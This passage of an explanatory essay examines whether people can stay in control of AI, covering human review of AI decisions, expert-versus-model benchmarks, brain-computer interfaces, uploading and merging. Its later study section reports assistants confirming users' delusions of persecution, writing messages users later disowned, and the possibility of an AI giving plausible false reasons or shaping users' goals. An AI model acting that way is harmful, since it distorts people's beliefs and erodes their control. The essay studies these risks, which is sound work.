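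Warning doctors against relying on the AI might have made these results worse by leading them to reject even more good advice. Campagner and colleagues also recommend training people on examples of the AI's mistakes, and designing AI to analyse problems differently from its users. These ideas fit the data better because they help people judge when to overrule the AI, not just how often. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, which the doctors may have trusted less than a system they used every day. The small study of spinal X-rays, which had the largest gain, used a real AI.

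An AI could also ask a person to check only the answers it is unsure about. Suppose an AI that is right 95% of the time flags 100 of its 1,000 answers, including half of its 50 errors. On average, the person in the earlier example would correct 5 of the 25 flagged errors and wrongly change 1.5 of the 75 flagged correct answers. Accuracy would rise to 95.35% instead of falling to 94.1%, and the person would check a tenth as many answers. This depends on how well the AI can identify answers that are likely to be wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that language models are overconfident when they state how sure they are, though the models tested are now old.

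### The speed limit

Even a person who improves every decision takes time. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that cannot be speeded up limits the speed of the whole. If people must do a share h of the original work and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose people must do a tenth of the work. If AI does the rest 10 times faster, the whole job goes 5.3 times faster, and if AI does it 100 times faster, the job goes 9.2 times faster. The job can never go more than 10 times faster, however fast the AI becomes, because the human tenth still takes as long as before.

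A rival that used the 100-times-faster AI for everything would finish about 11 times faster than the firm that kept people. This adds to the competitive pressure to remove people from decisions. The AI's speed matters much less where something else is the bottleneck, such as a drug trial that must follow patients for two years.

Hiring more people only partly removes the limit. Ten reviewers can handle ten times as many projects as one, but each project must still wait for its review. AI can shorten the review by summarising the evidence, but the reviewer then has to trust the summary. A faster link to the brain would reduce the time people spend taking in information and giving instructions, but not the time they spend thinking.

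The limit is much looser if people do less. Someone who used to spend 2,000 hours on a project could in principle do it up to 1,000 times faster by keeping two hours of the work. They could use those hours to choose the goal and look over the result, but could check very little of the work in between.

### Designing experiments

AI research is a good place to look for what humans still add, because AI companies have a strong incentive to automate it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models and human experts design experiments. Each model or expert described an experiment, and a separate AI wrote the code, ran it on one chip and reported the results. The model or expert then planned the next experiment, with at most 40 hours of computing time in total. Everyone used the same coding AI, so programming skill made no difference.

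Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best expert attempt was the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it could typically match the expert's result with less than half the computing time. The 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but the AI is more efficient even at the low end. Opus 5.5 also cost about one-thirtieth as much per attempt.

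The models' efficiency, meaning how quickly they reach a good result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 15 months.

*TasteVal* compares experts with AI but does not test them as a team. The experts could not use AI to help them design experiments or interpret the results, so nobody knows whether an expert advising Opus 5.5 would have beaten Opus 5.5 alone. To meet the synergy condition, the expert would have to stop more bad experiments than good ones. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick, clear feedback and gave everyone the problem to solve, whereas much of a researcher's work is deciding which problem deserves attention.

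### Choosing what to work on

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) argues that people are still better than AI at recognising which questions are important and not merely solvable. This is King's judgement about the field, not a test result.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing it. Baig and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had given clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while they estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Nearly all the models did about as well as chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

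The gap is less impressive than it looks because the test counts agreement with researchers as success. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The researchers' agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals in pairs. It rose to 68% after discussion, counting only preferences they felt strongly about, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals with a large difference in score. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no chance to discuss and revise their answers as the researchers did. The person who replied accepted this but preferred to give the models more time to reason.

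With only 92 pairs, each model's score could also be off by about ten percentage points. *TASTE* is therefore modest evidence that people still add something when they choose research directions, at least when they talk to each other first.

### Ordinary office work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In an October round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

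In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six models tested had met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

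This is the most encouraging of the three tests for people who want to stay useful. An employee who can see that a draft has missed the main finding can fix that error without introducing another. An AI reviewer that prefers the AI's draft is less likely to catch the error. But Epoch AI's staff wrote the standard and know what their organisation likes, an advantage that another organisation's staff would not have. The best score also rose by 17 points in about a month.

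In all three tests, people did best where the standard was hard to write down and nobody could quickly check the result. This fits the view of Margondai and colleagues that people should move from producing work to specifying, checking and overseeing it. They add that this shift has hardly shown up in jobs data so far. It may be temporary, because developers are trying to teach AI these skills too.

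### Authority without accuracy

People may not need to be more accurate than AI to stay relevant. A taxi passenger contributes nothing to the driving but still decides where the taxi goes. Similarly, people could choose the goals, leave the means to AI, and keep the legal authority to stop it.

This argument has force because the synergy condition applies only to questions whose right answer does not depend on the person. Whether a scan shows a fracture does not depend on what the patient wants, but whether the patient should accept severe side effects for six more months of life partly does. An AI might predict the patient's choice very accurately, but the patient could still change their mind, and the new choice would not be an error.

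A person's authority to overrule an AI can also be worth keeping when it makes decisions less accurate on average, because some errors are much worse than others. In the earlier example of an AI that is right 95% of the time, the person fixed 10 errors and introduced 19. The review would be worthwhile if each error the person fixed would have done more than 1.9 times as much harm as each one they introduced. An officer who can veto a missile launch may sometimes delay a justified one, but most people would accept many such delays to prevent one mistaken launch.

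Choosing goals also takes little time, so people can do it without slowing an AI down much. A firm whose owners set its goals once a year might be almost as fast as one with no people.

People have to notice when an AI is not serving their ends, which can be difficult. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how well people without expert knowledge could check the answers of GPT-4, a model from 2023. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. After doing their own research online, participants became more confident in its answers, even when they were wrong. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong, but did not improve their accuracy overall.

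An earlier study seemed more hopeful, because people who questioned a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues re-examined its data and found that this advantage arose because people could often answer from their own knowledge when they had it and accept the model's answer when they did not. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. This advantage disappears once the model can answer every question its user can. People could ask a second AI to check the first, but it may make the same errors.

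Ends are also hard to separate from means. An owner who tells an AI to make a company grow has not said whether it may fire half the staff, sell to a dictator or buy up rivals. The AI will have to settle thousands of such questions, and reviewing them all would take the owner a great deal of time. As the AI settles more of them, the owner's original choice determines less of what the company becomes.

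Authority that nobody uses can also become a formality. A bill passed by the British Parliament needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. A king who refused today would probably lose the power to do so. People who always approve an AI's recommendations could end up in the same position, where their approval is still required but nobody expects them to withhold it.

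One way to tell whether a person still has authority is to ask what would happen if they chose differently. An organisation could test this by having its AI prepare several workable plans, letting people choose one, and later checking whether the AI carried it out. It could also hold occasional drills in which someone orders the AI to stop. But if the organisation could no longer function without the AI, its staff could not give that order without halting the organisation's own work, even though they were allowed to.

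## Could brain-computer interfaces let people keep up with AI?

People would have more control over an AI if they could follow its work and correct it along the way. This is hard when the AI works much faster than they can read, type or talk. Supporters of brain-computer interfaces hope to solve this problem by connecting the brain directly to the machine.

### The bandwidth argument

Elon Musk said in 2018 that Neuralink's long-term purpose was to let people live in symbiosis with AI. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that he thought this impossible with existing connections because "we have a bandwidth problem". Bandwidth is the amount of information, measured in bits, that a link carries per second. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Musk considered fingers far too slow and wanted electrodes in the brain to carry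 instructions instead.

His argument assumes that the brain has much more information to send than the fingers can convey. It also assumes that a person with a faster link would improve on what the AI does alone, but people often don't when the AI is more accurate than they are.

### Buterin's route to merging

Buterin's 2023 essay starts from a pessimistic premise. He expects somebody to build a superintelligence eventually, unless a world government watches every small group with a few computers. If it thinks a thousand times faster than people do, no group of people using tools with their hands could compete with it. He therefore wants people and computers to become steadily more closely connected:

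1. People use AI as a tool and give it frequent feedback. A designer, for example, adjusts a picture as it develops instead of ordering a finished one.
2. Brain-computer interfaces cut each exchange from seconds to milliseconds, and make it less effort to ask a computer for facts or suggestions.
3. Advances in biology improve the brain itself.
4. Uploading combines the two paths by running human minds on computers.

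Buterin considers this safer than leaving AI to work alone because people would take part in each decision and keep "meaningful agency", as FXStreet (2023) reported. An AI that gets constant direction also has less need to make its own long-term plans. According to ForkLog, he concludes that merging is the most natural path to a future that is both superintelligent and human.

However, nobody can make a conscious decision in a few milliseconds. People take about a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. If an AI took 1,000 steps a second, a person making five decisions a second could take part in only one step in 200. They would still have to leave the rest to the AI and hope it consulted them about the important ones.

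### How an interface works

Brain cells signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, which an electrode can detect if it is close enough. To install Neuralink's implant, a surgeon removes a small disc of skull and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. Vance's *The Merge* describes this operation on Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down and became the company's first user in January 2024.

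Software then has to work out what the pulses mean. The user tries to move a cursor towards a series of targets, and the software learns which patterns of activity go with which movements. It may have to relearn them later because the signals change over time. Speech implants work similarly. Their electrodes pick up activity while the person tries to talk, as NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* explains. A decoder typically estimates which sounds the person is attempting, and a language model chooses the most likely words.

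These devices therefore read attempted movements, which are only a small part of what goes on in a mind. A device that decoded more could pick up words the user doesn't want to send, because a word may be active in the brain when someone is reading it, holding it back or merely considering it (Jiang, 2026, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*). The user would have to confirm which words to send, and this takes time. Jiang expects confirmation to limit the speed more and more as decoders improve.

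Adding electrodes can make a device more accurate without giving its user more to say. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who works at the implant company Paradromics, compares this to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the number itself takes very little data to send. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a rate of over 200 bits a second for the company's own implant, but that figure measures how much the device can transmit, not how fast a person can decide what to transmit.

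### What the devices could do in 2026

The best evidence that implants are useful in daily life comes from Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. A team at the University of California, Davis, published results from his 256-electrode implant in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Harrell used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced nearly two million words (Constantin, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, 2026). He could communicate at 56 words a minute, with 99% accuracy in controlled tests. He also works full time. He did all this without researchers there to help, according to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026).

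Two million words in 3,800 hours averages only about 9 words a minute, far below the device's top speed. This is not surprising, since Harrell also used the implant to operate his computer, and people spend much of a working day reading, listening and thinking. But it suggests that a faster link would go unused much of the time.

Neuralink had 21 users in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and more than 30 by November. In October the company announced that one of them had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits a second, according to Antipov's *Рекорд мозга* (2026). Neuralink had also trained an AI model on 50,000 hours of brain signals, which made calibration several times faster, according to Jin's *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026).

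In the usual cursor test, the computer lights up one square on a grid and the user clicks on it. A correct click on one of N equally likely squares carries log₂N bits. On a grid of 900 squares, that would be about 9.8 bits, so 11.32 bits a second would be slightly more than one correct click a second. Because the computer chooses the target, the score measures how quickly the user can hit it and leaves out the time people normally need to decide what they want.

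Merge Labs, which Sam Altman backs, and Bridge Neurotech hope to avoid surgery by developing interfaces that use ultrasound. In *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that Bridge was recruiting healthy adults for its first human study, which would measure their brain activity while they did simple tasks. Ultrasound of this kind detects changes in blood flow, which lag brain cell activity by a second or more. It may be good at showing which parts of the brain are active, but it is poorly suited to the rapid exchanges Buterin has in mind.

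### Restoring ability and exceeding it

For someone who cannot speak, communicating at 56 words a minute can make it possible to work and have a social life again. That speed would be no use to a healthy person, who can talk about three times as fast. To compare speech with cursor control, we can convert words into bits. English is so predictable that each letter carries about one bit on average, so a word carries about five.

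| Task | With the device (bits per second) | Healthy people (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor with a headband | 0.3–0.5 | 4.8–6.4 |
| Moving a cursor with Neuralink's implant | up to 11.3 | 8–10 |
| Speaking with the UC Davis implant | 4.7 | 13 |

The headband figures come from *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*. The healthy users in the first two rows all used a mouse, but in different tests, so the rows should not be compared.

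Neuralink's implant is the only one that beats healthy people using a computer mouse, and its record is about 13% above the top of their normal range. This is a remarkable result for people who cannot move their hands. But few healthy people would have brain surgery to move a cursor slightly faster, and slow cursor movement rarely stops anyone from supervising an AI.

### Writing to the brain

An AI also has to get information back to the person. Putting signals into the brain is harder than reading them, because the device has to produce a pattern that the brain can interpret. Cochlear implants do this well, and more than a million people have received one. But they stimulate the nerve from the ear rather than the brain itself, and users often need months of practice to understand speech.

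Vision has been more difficult. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind and the leading companies had gone out of business. A newer implant did better in a trial that Frank Holz and colleagues published in 2025. After a year, 26 of the 32 patients examined could read noticeably more of an eye chart than before. Neuralink wants to bypass the eye and stimulate the brain directly. It has put a visual implant in a blind cat called Kaya, and its *Clinical Trials* page lists its human vision trial as "upcoming".

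Some enthusiasts hope to go further and load skills into the brain like files. Jiang explains that this is unlikely to work for physical skills, because a pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and hearing, and would not fit someone else's. Learning to ride a bicycle similarly means making errors, feeling them and correcting them until brain, body and bicycle work together. Brain stimulation might speed up this practice but could not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether facts and ideas could be written directly into the brain.

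Even a perfect way of sending data to the brain might not help people keep up with AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom pointed out that the eyes already send the brain almost 10 million bits a second, and that a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. He concluded that the limit is how fast the brain can understand data, so sending in more would do little good.

### Ten bits a second

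Zheng and Meister put a number on how slow it is. They reviewed measurements from nearly a century of research, and from games and competitions, and estimated that people act on about 10 bits of information a second. A very fast typist, for example, writes two words a second:

2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

This counts only differences that matter to the task. Hitting a key slightly harder does not change the text, so it adds nothing.

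The typist's fingers might limit the rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that depend less on movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One champion studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits a second. A record holder who memorised the order of a pack of cards reached 17.7 bits a second. If the brain could take in information hundreds of times faster than the hands can express it, these people should have been much quicker.

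Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the belief that our inner life is much faster than our outward behaviour. They argue that because we could do any of about 1,000 different things in the next second, we feel as though we could do them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes he used, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

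### Is the estimate right?

Ten bits a second is a rough estimate, because the figure depends on what one counts. Speech carries about 39 bits a second counting its sounds but only about 13 counting its words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025). Zheng and Meister's own table includes 28–45 bits a second for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects. But even if the true limit were 50, a perfect link would make a fast typist at most five times faster, not nearly enough to match an AI that thinks a thousand times faster.

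The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that Zheng and Meister leave out the unconscious signals that keep us upright or help us recover from a stumble. He told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". His objection matters for robotic limbs but does little to support Musk's argument, because people don't use these signals to supervise an AI. According to Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister accepts that people might also learn or respond unconsciously at much higher rates, but says there is no known example.

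Jiang's more important doubt is that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain that nobody has found a way to access. The cube and card results make a very fast stream less likely, but they too depend on memory and on what people could later reproduce. An implant that let someone compose original text at several hundred words a minute would be good evidence that Musk was right. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, suspects this will never happen. He told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit that neural engineering may be unable to bypass.

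Angle accepts that thought is slow but still wants faster implants. He argues that a paralysed person who tells a robot to pour a beer into their mouth gets the drink but loses the experience of moving. Leaving the movement to an AI "copilot" reduces their agency. Preserving that agency is a good reason to build high-bandwidth implants for people with disabilities. But controlling each movement of an arm takes longer than asking a machine to do the job, so such control would not help anyone keep up with AI.

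At ten bits a second, a person could in principle tell an AI which of 1,024 plans (2¹⁰) to follow every second, if they already knew what each plan involved. In practice, understanding the plans would take far longer than choosing one. An AI that explained them well might therefore help its user more than extra electrodes would, although it would also decide which plans the user saw.

### How much faster would a person be?

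Suppose someone directing an AI thinks for one second and then types for two. An implant that cut the typing to 0.02 seconds would reduce the total from 3 seconds to 1.02, making the person about 2.9 times faster. Even an instant link could not make them more than three times faster, because the second of thinking would remain (an example of Amdahl's law).

The gain depends on how much thinking the task requires:

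| Thinking time before two seconds of typing | Total with the implant | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.12 seconds | 17.5 times |
| 1 second | 1.02 seconds | 2.9 times |
| 10 seconds | 10.02 seconds | 1.2 times |
| 60 seconds | 60.02 seconds | 1.03 times |

Implants would thus help most with quick, routine commands, which are also the easiest to leave to an AI, and least with deciding whether an AI's plan is wise. A machine that did everything a thousand times faster than a person without an implant would finish the one-second task in 0.003 seconds, 340 times faster than the person with the implant.

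Many people could get much of the same benefit without surgery by dictating. The average person types 51 words a minute, so dictating at 160 would be about three times as fast.

### Would implants arrive in time?

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration let Neuralink start a trial called LINK, Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. It is the first pivotal trial of an implanted brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial whose results a company can use to seek approval for sale. Neuralink reached this stage ten years after it was founded in 2016.

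The LINK trial will follow participants for 24 months after surgery, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If the last participant had surgery at the end of 2027, follow-up would run until the end of 2029, and the regulator would still have to review the results. Even then, the trial would mainly show whether the implant suits people with ALS. Healthy people have much more to lose from bleeding, infection or a device that stops working. In the weeks after Arbaugh's operation, most of his implant's threads pulled out of place, and Neuralink had to adjust its software to restore his control of the cursor.

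Forecast timelines for AI are now much shorter than this. Some forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers by 2027 or 2028. Buterin's emergency pause would last only a year or two, so it might end before a single group of patients had completed such a trial.

Implants would then have to become widespread. Bridge Neurotech's founder, Will Biederman, says only around 100 people have received implanted interfaces. Reaching 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people, would take almost 20 years if the number doubled every year, and about six years if it grew tenfold every year.

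Trent McConaghy, who works on AI and blockchain, thinks demand could speed up the development of brain-computer interfaces. He argues in his slides, *bci/acc*, that AI will soon be too capable to contain, that nobody has an effective way to slow or stop its development, and that people therefore need what he calls a competitive substrate. He proposes adding a silicon "co-brain" with at least 100 times the storage and computing power of a biological brain. People would start with glasses, eye-tracking and headsets that let them send silent messages or look up recorded memories. Once they wanted better performance, they would demand implants.

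McConaghy complains that regulators devote 95% of their attention to the safety of treatments for particular illnesses and 5% to the risk that AI poses to everyone. He expects that risk to lead Western governments to relax their rules, or "hungry smaller nations" to do so first. A government could decide that faster approval was worth some extra danger, but finding out what an implant does to a brain over five years would still take five years. The slides also treat bandwidth as the co-brain's only limit. If conscious thought is the real limit, a faster link would mostly let the silicon part do more by itself. McConaghy insists that "it's all still you", but whether that is true depends on what makes someone the same person and who controls the silicon.

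In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that augmenting our brains is probably the only way to keep up with AI, but that devices outside the skull may be enough, which would avoid much of the delay. Earphones already edit what people hear, and AI is good at finding meaning in crude signals, so it might learn a lot from a sensor in an earbud. Ball also points out that writing changed how people think without surgery, and suggests that a better way of presenting information might do the same.

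Ball's suggestion about better ways of presenting information is the most promising of these replies, because it could help people think as well as communicate, and it needs no medical trial. His case for brain sensors is weaker. The headband in the earlier table was at least ten times slower than a mouse, and AI would have to greatly improve its decoding before such a device beat speaking aloud. Ball says that nobody knows whether any of these technologies will let people keep pace.

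### Who would get an implant?

If implants did make people much more capable, those who had them could pull ahead of everyone else. Price is the most obvious barrier to getting one. Musk has said that an implant could eventually cost $1,000–2,000 and take ten minutes to fit, according to the investment research firm Sacra, but this is a seller's hope for a product that is not yet on sale. Even at $1,000 each, implants for all 8 billion people would cost $8 trillion. Some people could not have the surgery for medical reasons, and others would refuse it.

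An implant powerful enough to match a superintelligence might let its first users stop others from catching up. Supporters can reply that mobile phones were once luxuries too, but phones took decades to spread and did not give early users that much of an advantage. If implants did, merging would concentrate power, which supporters of decentralised AI want to prevent. Equal access would also have to include the AI that the implant connects to, since a cheap implant connected to an old model would be little help against a rival with the newest one.

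The objection about unequal access conflicts with the one about slow thought. If an implant makes its user only three times faster at some tasks, unequal access would be unfair but would hardly create a ruling class. Differences in the AI people used would matter more. Unequal access to implants would be a serious danger only if Musk is largely right about bandwidth.

Widespread access could itself pressure people to get implants. Once most applicants for a job had them, the rest might need one just to be considered, even if nobody gained an advantage over anyone else. Ball hopes people will be able to opt out of merging, and his biggest worry is that this may be impossible. He doubts that markets alone would protect that choice.

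### What uploading would change

Uploading could speed up thinking itself, which implants don't do, because a computer could run the mind faster than the brain does. If an upload thought 1,000 times faster than a biological brain, the second of thinking in the earlier example would take 0.001 seconds. With a link that took 0.02 seconds, the whole task would take 0.021 seconds, about 143 times faster than the original 3 seconds, and the link would be the slow part, as Musk says it is today.

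Uploaded copies of a person could also work in parallel. Meister told Scientific American that the brain's slowness would be less puzzling if people could have 1,000 thoughts at once. A thousand copies could in a sense do this, but they would have to divide the work and explain their results to each other, as employees do. Buterin adds that uploads would be easier to protect than human bodies because they could make backups.

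Simulating a human mind is a long way off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram is not enough to run a mind, because a simulation must also include how each connection behaves and changes as the brain learns.

Even a working upload might fall behind AI. Developers can replace an AI's entire design when they find a better one, but someone who uploads to survive as themselves can accept only limited changes. An upload might also need far more computing power than an AI doing the same job, which would put it at a disadvantage wherever employers chose the cheaper worker.

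AI could speed up the necessary brain research, perhaps dramatically. But if it takes superintelligent AI to make uploading possible, people will need some other way to stay in control of that AI until uploading is available.

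## Who is in control when a person and an AI act as one?

A faster link to AI, or even an uploaded mind, protects human agency only if the person directs what they and the AI do together. Supporters of merging often assume that the person will be in control.

### One team

Altman argued in 2017 that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant. He expected superhuman AI to arrive unless people destroyed themselves first, so he thought merging with it was probably the best outcome available. People and AI would then be one team whose members all cared about each other.

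Altman's argument also depends on the merged system still pursuing what the person wants. Merging can end a conflict between two rivals, but so can one absorbing the other. If the AI had its own goals and did most of the thinking, the person would lose control without any conflict. If the AI already cared about the person, the two could live in peace without merging. Shared goals are what prevent the conflict, and Altman does not explain why merging would produce them.

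Merging might bring the person's and the AI's goals closer, since an AI that worked with someone all day could learn a lot about what they care about. But the machine can also influence the person. When Altman argued that the merge had already begun, his examples were of people losing control to machines. He said that phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel, and that he had been extremely addicted to the internet himself until he made a real effort to stop.

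### Torres's criticism

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who would own the computers that ran uploaded minds, and who would get to merge. Torres expects the billionaires who are already buying bunkers to exclude everyone else from merging. They also argue that uploaded minds could swap memories so easily that they would stop being individuals and become a hive mind. Torres considers this a new species, so humanity would have ended. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* also argues that merging would end humanity, and warns that a dictator could torture an uploaded person forever because software does not age.

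A defender of merging can answer the charge of extinction by arguing that extinction is terrible mainly because people die and nobody comes after them. If everyone chose to upload and survived, a biological species would end without anybody dying. This reply works only if the upload is the same person as the one who uploaded. The defender can add that Altman's merge covers much more than uploading, including close friendship with a chatbot. Torres's evidence about access is also thin, because we can infer little from the habits of some billionaires about what governments would allow or companies would sell.

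The question about ownership is harder to answer. An upload would always need a computer to run on, and the computer's owner could pause, copy or edit the upload, which is more power than any ruler has ever had over a subject.

*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) recommends merging with AI as a hedge against both extinction and irrelevance, but also describes how people could lose control in the process. Estep imagines a car whose self-driving system learns from the driver and gradually takes over, until the steering wheel no longer does anything. He sees something similar at Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted by May 2026, up from a few percent in early 2025, and engineers now mostly direct and review. Estep wants people to settle the terms of the merger while they still can, but he does not explain how a person inside a human-AI hybrid would stay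 in control.

### When a tool is part of the mind

Asking who controls whom assumes that the person and the AI are separate. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that a tool can be part of someone's mind. Tetris players, for example, can turn a falling block on the screen in about 0.3 seconds but need about a second to turn it in their heads, so they often turn it on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers count this as thinking, because we would call it thinking if it happened in the head.

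Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They point out that Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook, can easily get at what is in it, automatically trusts it, and consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They are less sure that the last feature is necessary for belief.

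If an AI can be part of a person's mind, merging with it need not mean submitting to an outsider, but it also gives outsiders a new way to influence that person. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto whose brain is identical to Otto's, but who believes the museum is on 51st Street because he wrote that address in his notebook by mistake. They leave open what Otto would believe if someone else altered his notebook, but they conclude that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

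An AI assistant fits the notebook's conditions badly. It produces answers that its user has never seen, so the user cannot have accepted them beforehand. The conditions also require automatic trust, which Margondai and colleagues call the main way in which human-AI teams fail. They conclude that people who use a language model well are consulting it, not extending their minds, and prefer the term "AI extender", which does not require automatic trust. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes different conditions. The person and the AI must adapt to each other, the AI must do the same job as a mental process, and the two must causally affect each other.

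Meeting either set of conditions would not show that the person is in charge. Parts of someone's own brain can work against them, as happens in addiction. An AI could likewise be part of a person's mind and still push them towards things they would reject on reflection.

### Signs that the person directs the pair

Suppose Ana's assistant handles her email, money and diary, and advises her to take a job in another city. If she accepts, an observer could not tell from that alone whether she had used the assistant or obeyed it. It would help to know what other options she has.

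| What Ana can do | Evidence that she can | How she could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Set goals | The advice changes when she changes what she wants | The assistant suggests her goals and she adopts them |
| Understand reasons | She can predict how a new fact would change the advice | It gives her a plausible reason that is not the real one |
| Refuse | She sometimes turns down advice, and the assistant accepts this | It rephrases the advice until she agrees |
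| Disconnect | She can manage for a week without it | She no longer has the skills or records she needs |

Nobody has to keep all four abilities for every decision. *AI as IA* (2025) points out that people face many decisions they do not especially value making themselves. Ana may gladly let the assistant choose her electricity supplier, but her choice of career is different if she wants it to express her own values.

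The ability to set goals is the hardest to check, because an assistant could shape Ana's wishes and then obey them perfectly. One proposed safeguard is a "Socratic" adviser, which asks questions that help users work out their own view. Even this adviser would influence users through its choice of questions.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Researchers can now estimate how often assistants weaken some of these abilities. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

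For example, someone may be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince them that the forest is worthless scrub. It could pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about nature. Or it could write a public comment for them that does not reflect their opinion.

A conversation rarely reveals a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written.

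| What the researchers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

Sharma and colleagues rated the potential moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In some of the worst cases, the AI confirmed a user's belief that family members or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users, and some who sent them later said things like "it wasn't me".

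A rate per conversation can make the problem look rarer than it is for people who talk to an AI every day. If severe cases were spread randomly across conversations, someone with three conversations a day, or about 1,100 a year, would have about a 57% chance of at least one in a year. The cases probably cluster among a much smaller group of troubled users, but Sharma and colleagues could not check this because they looked at each conversation separately and could not follow anyone over time.

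In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. So were conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when users had acted or made a judgement against their own values, and these users often said they regretted it. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that users are in control, and a company that trained its AI on such ratings could make disempowerment worse. In the researchers' tests, Anthropic's own training model did not clearly encourage or reliably discourage disempowering answers.

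These figures come from one company's product, and two of the four researchers work for that company. The AI's ratings were usually close to human ones, but not exact. Among conversations that users rated, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect a change in the models, their users, or which users leave ratings.

### Losing the skill to refuse

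Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off by their definition. Losing a skill matters for control when people need that skill to notice bad advice or manage without the AI.

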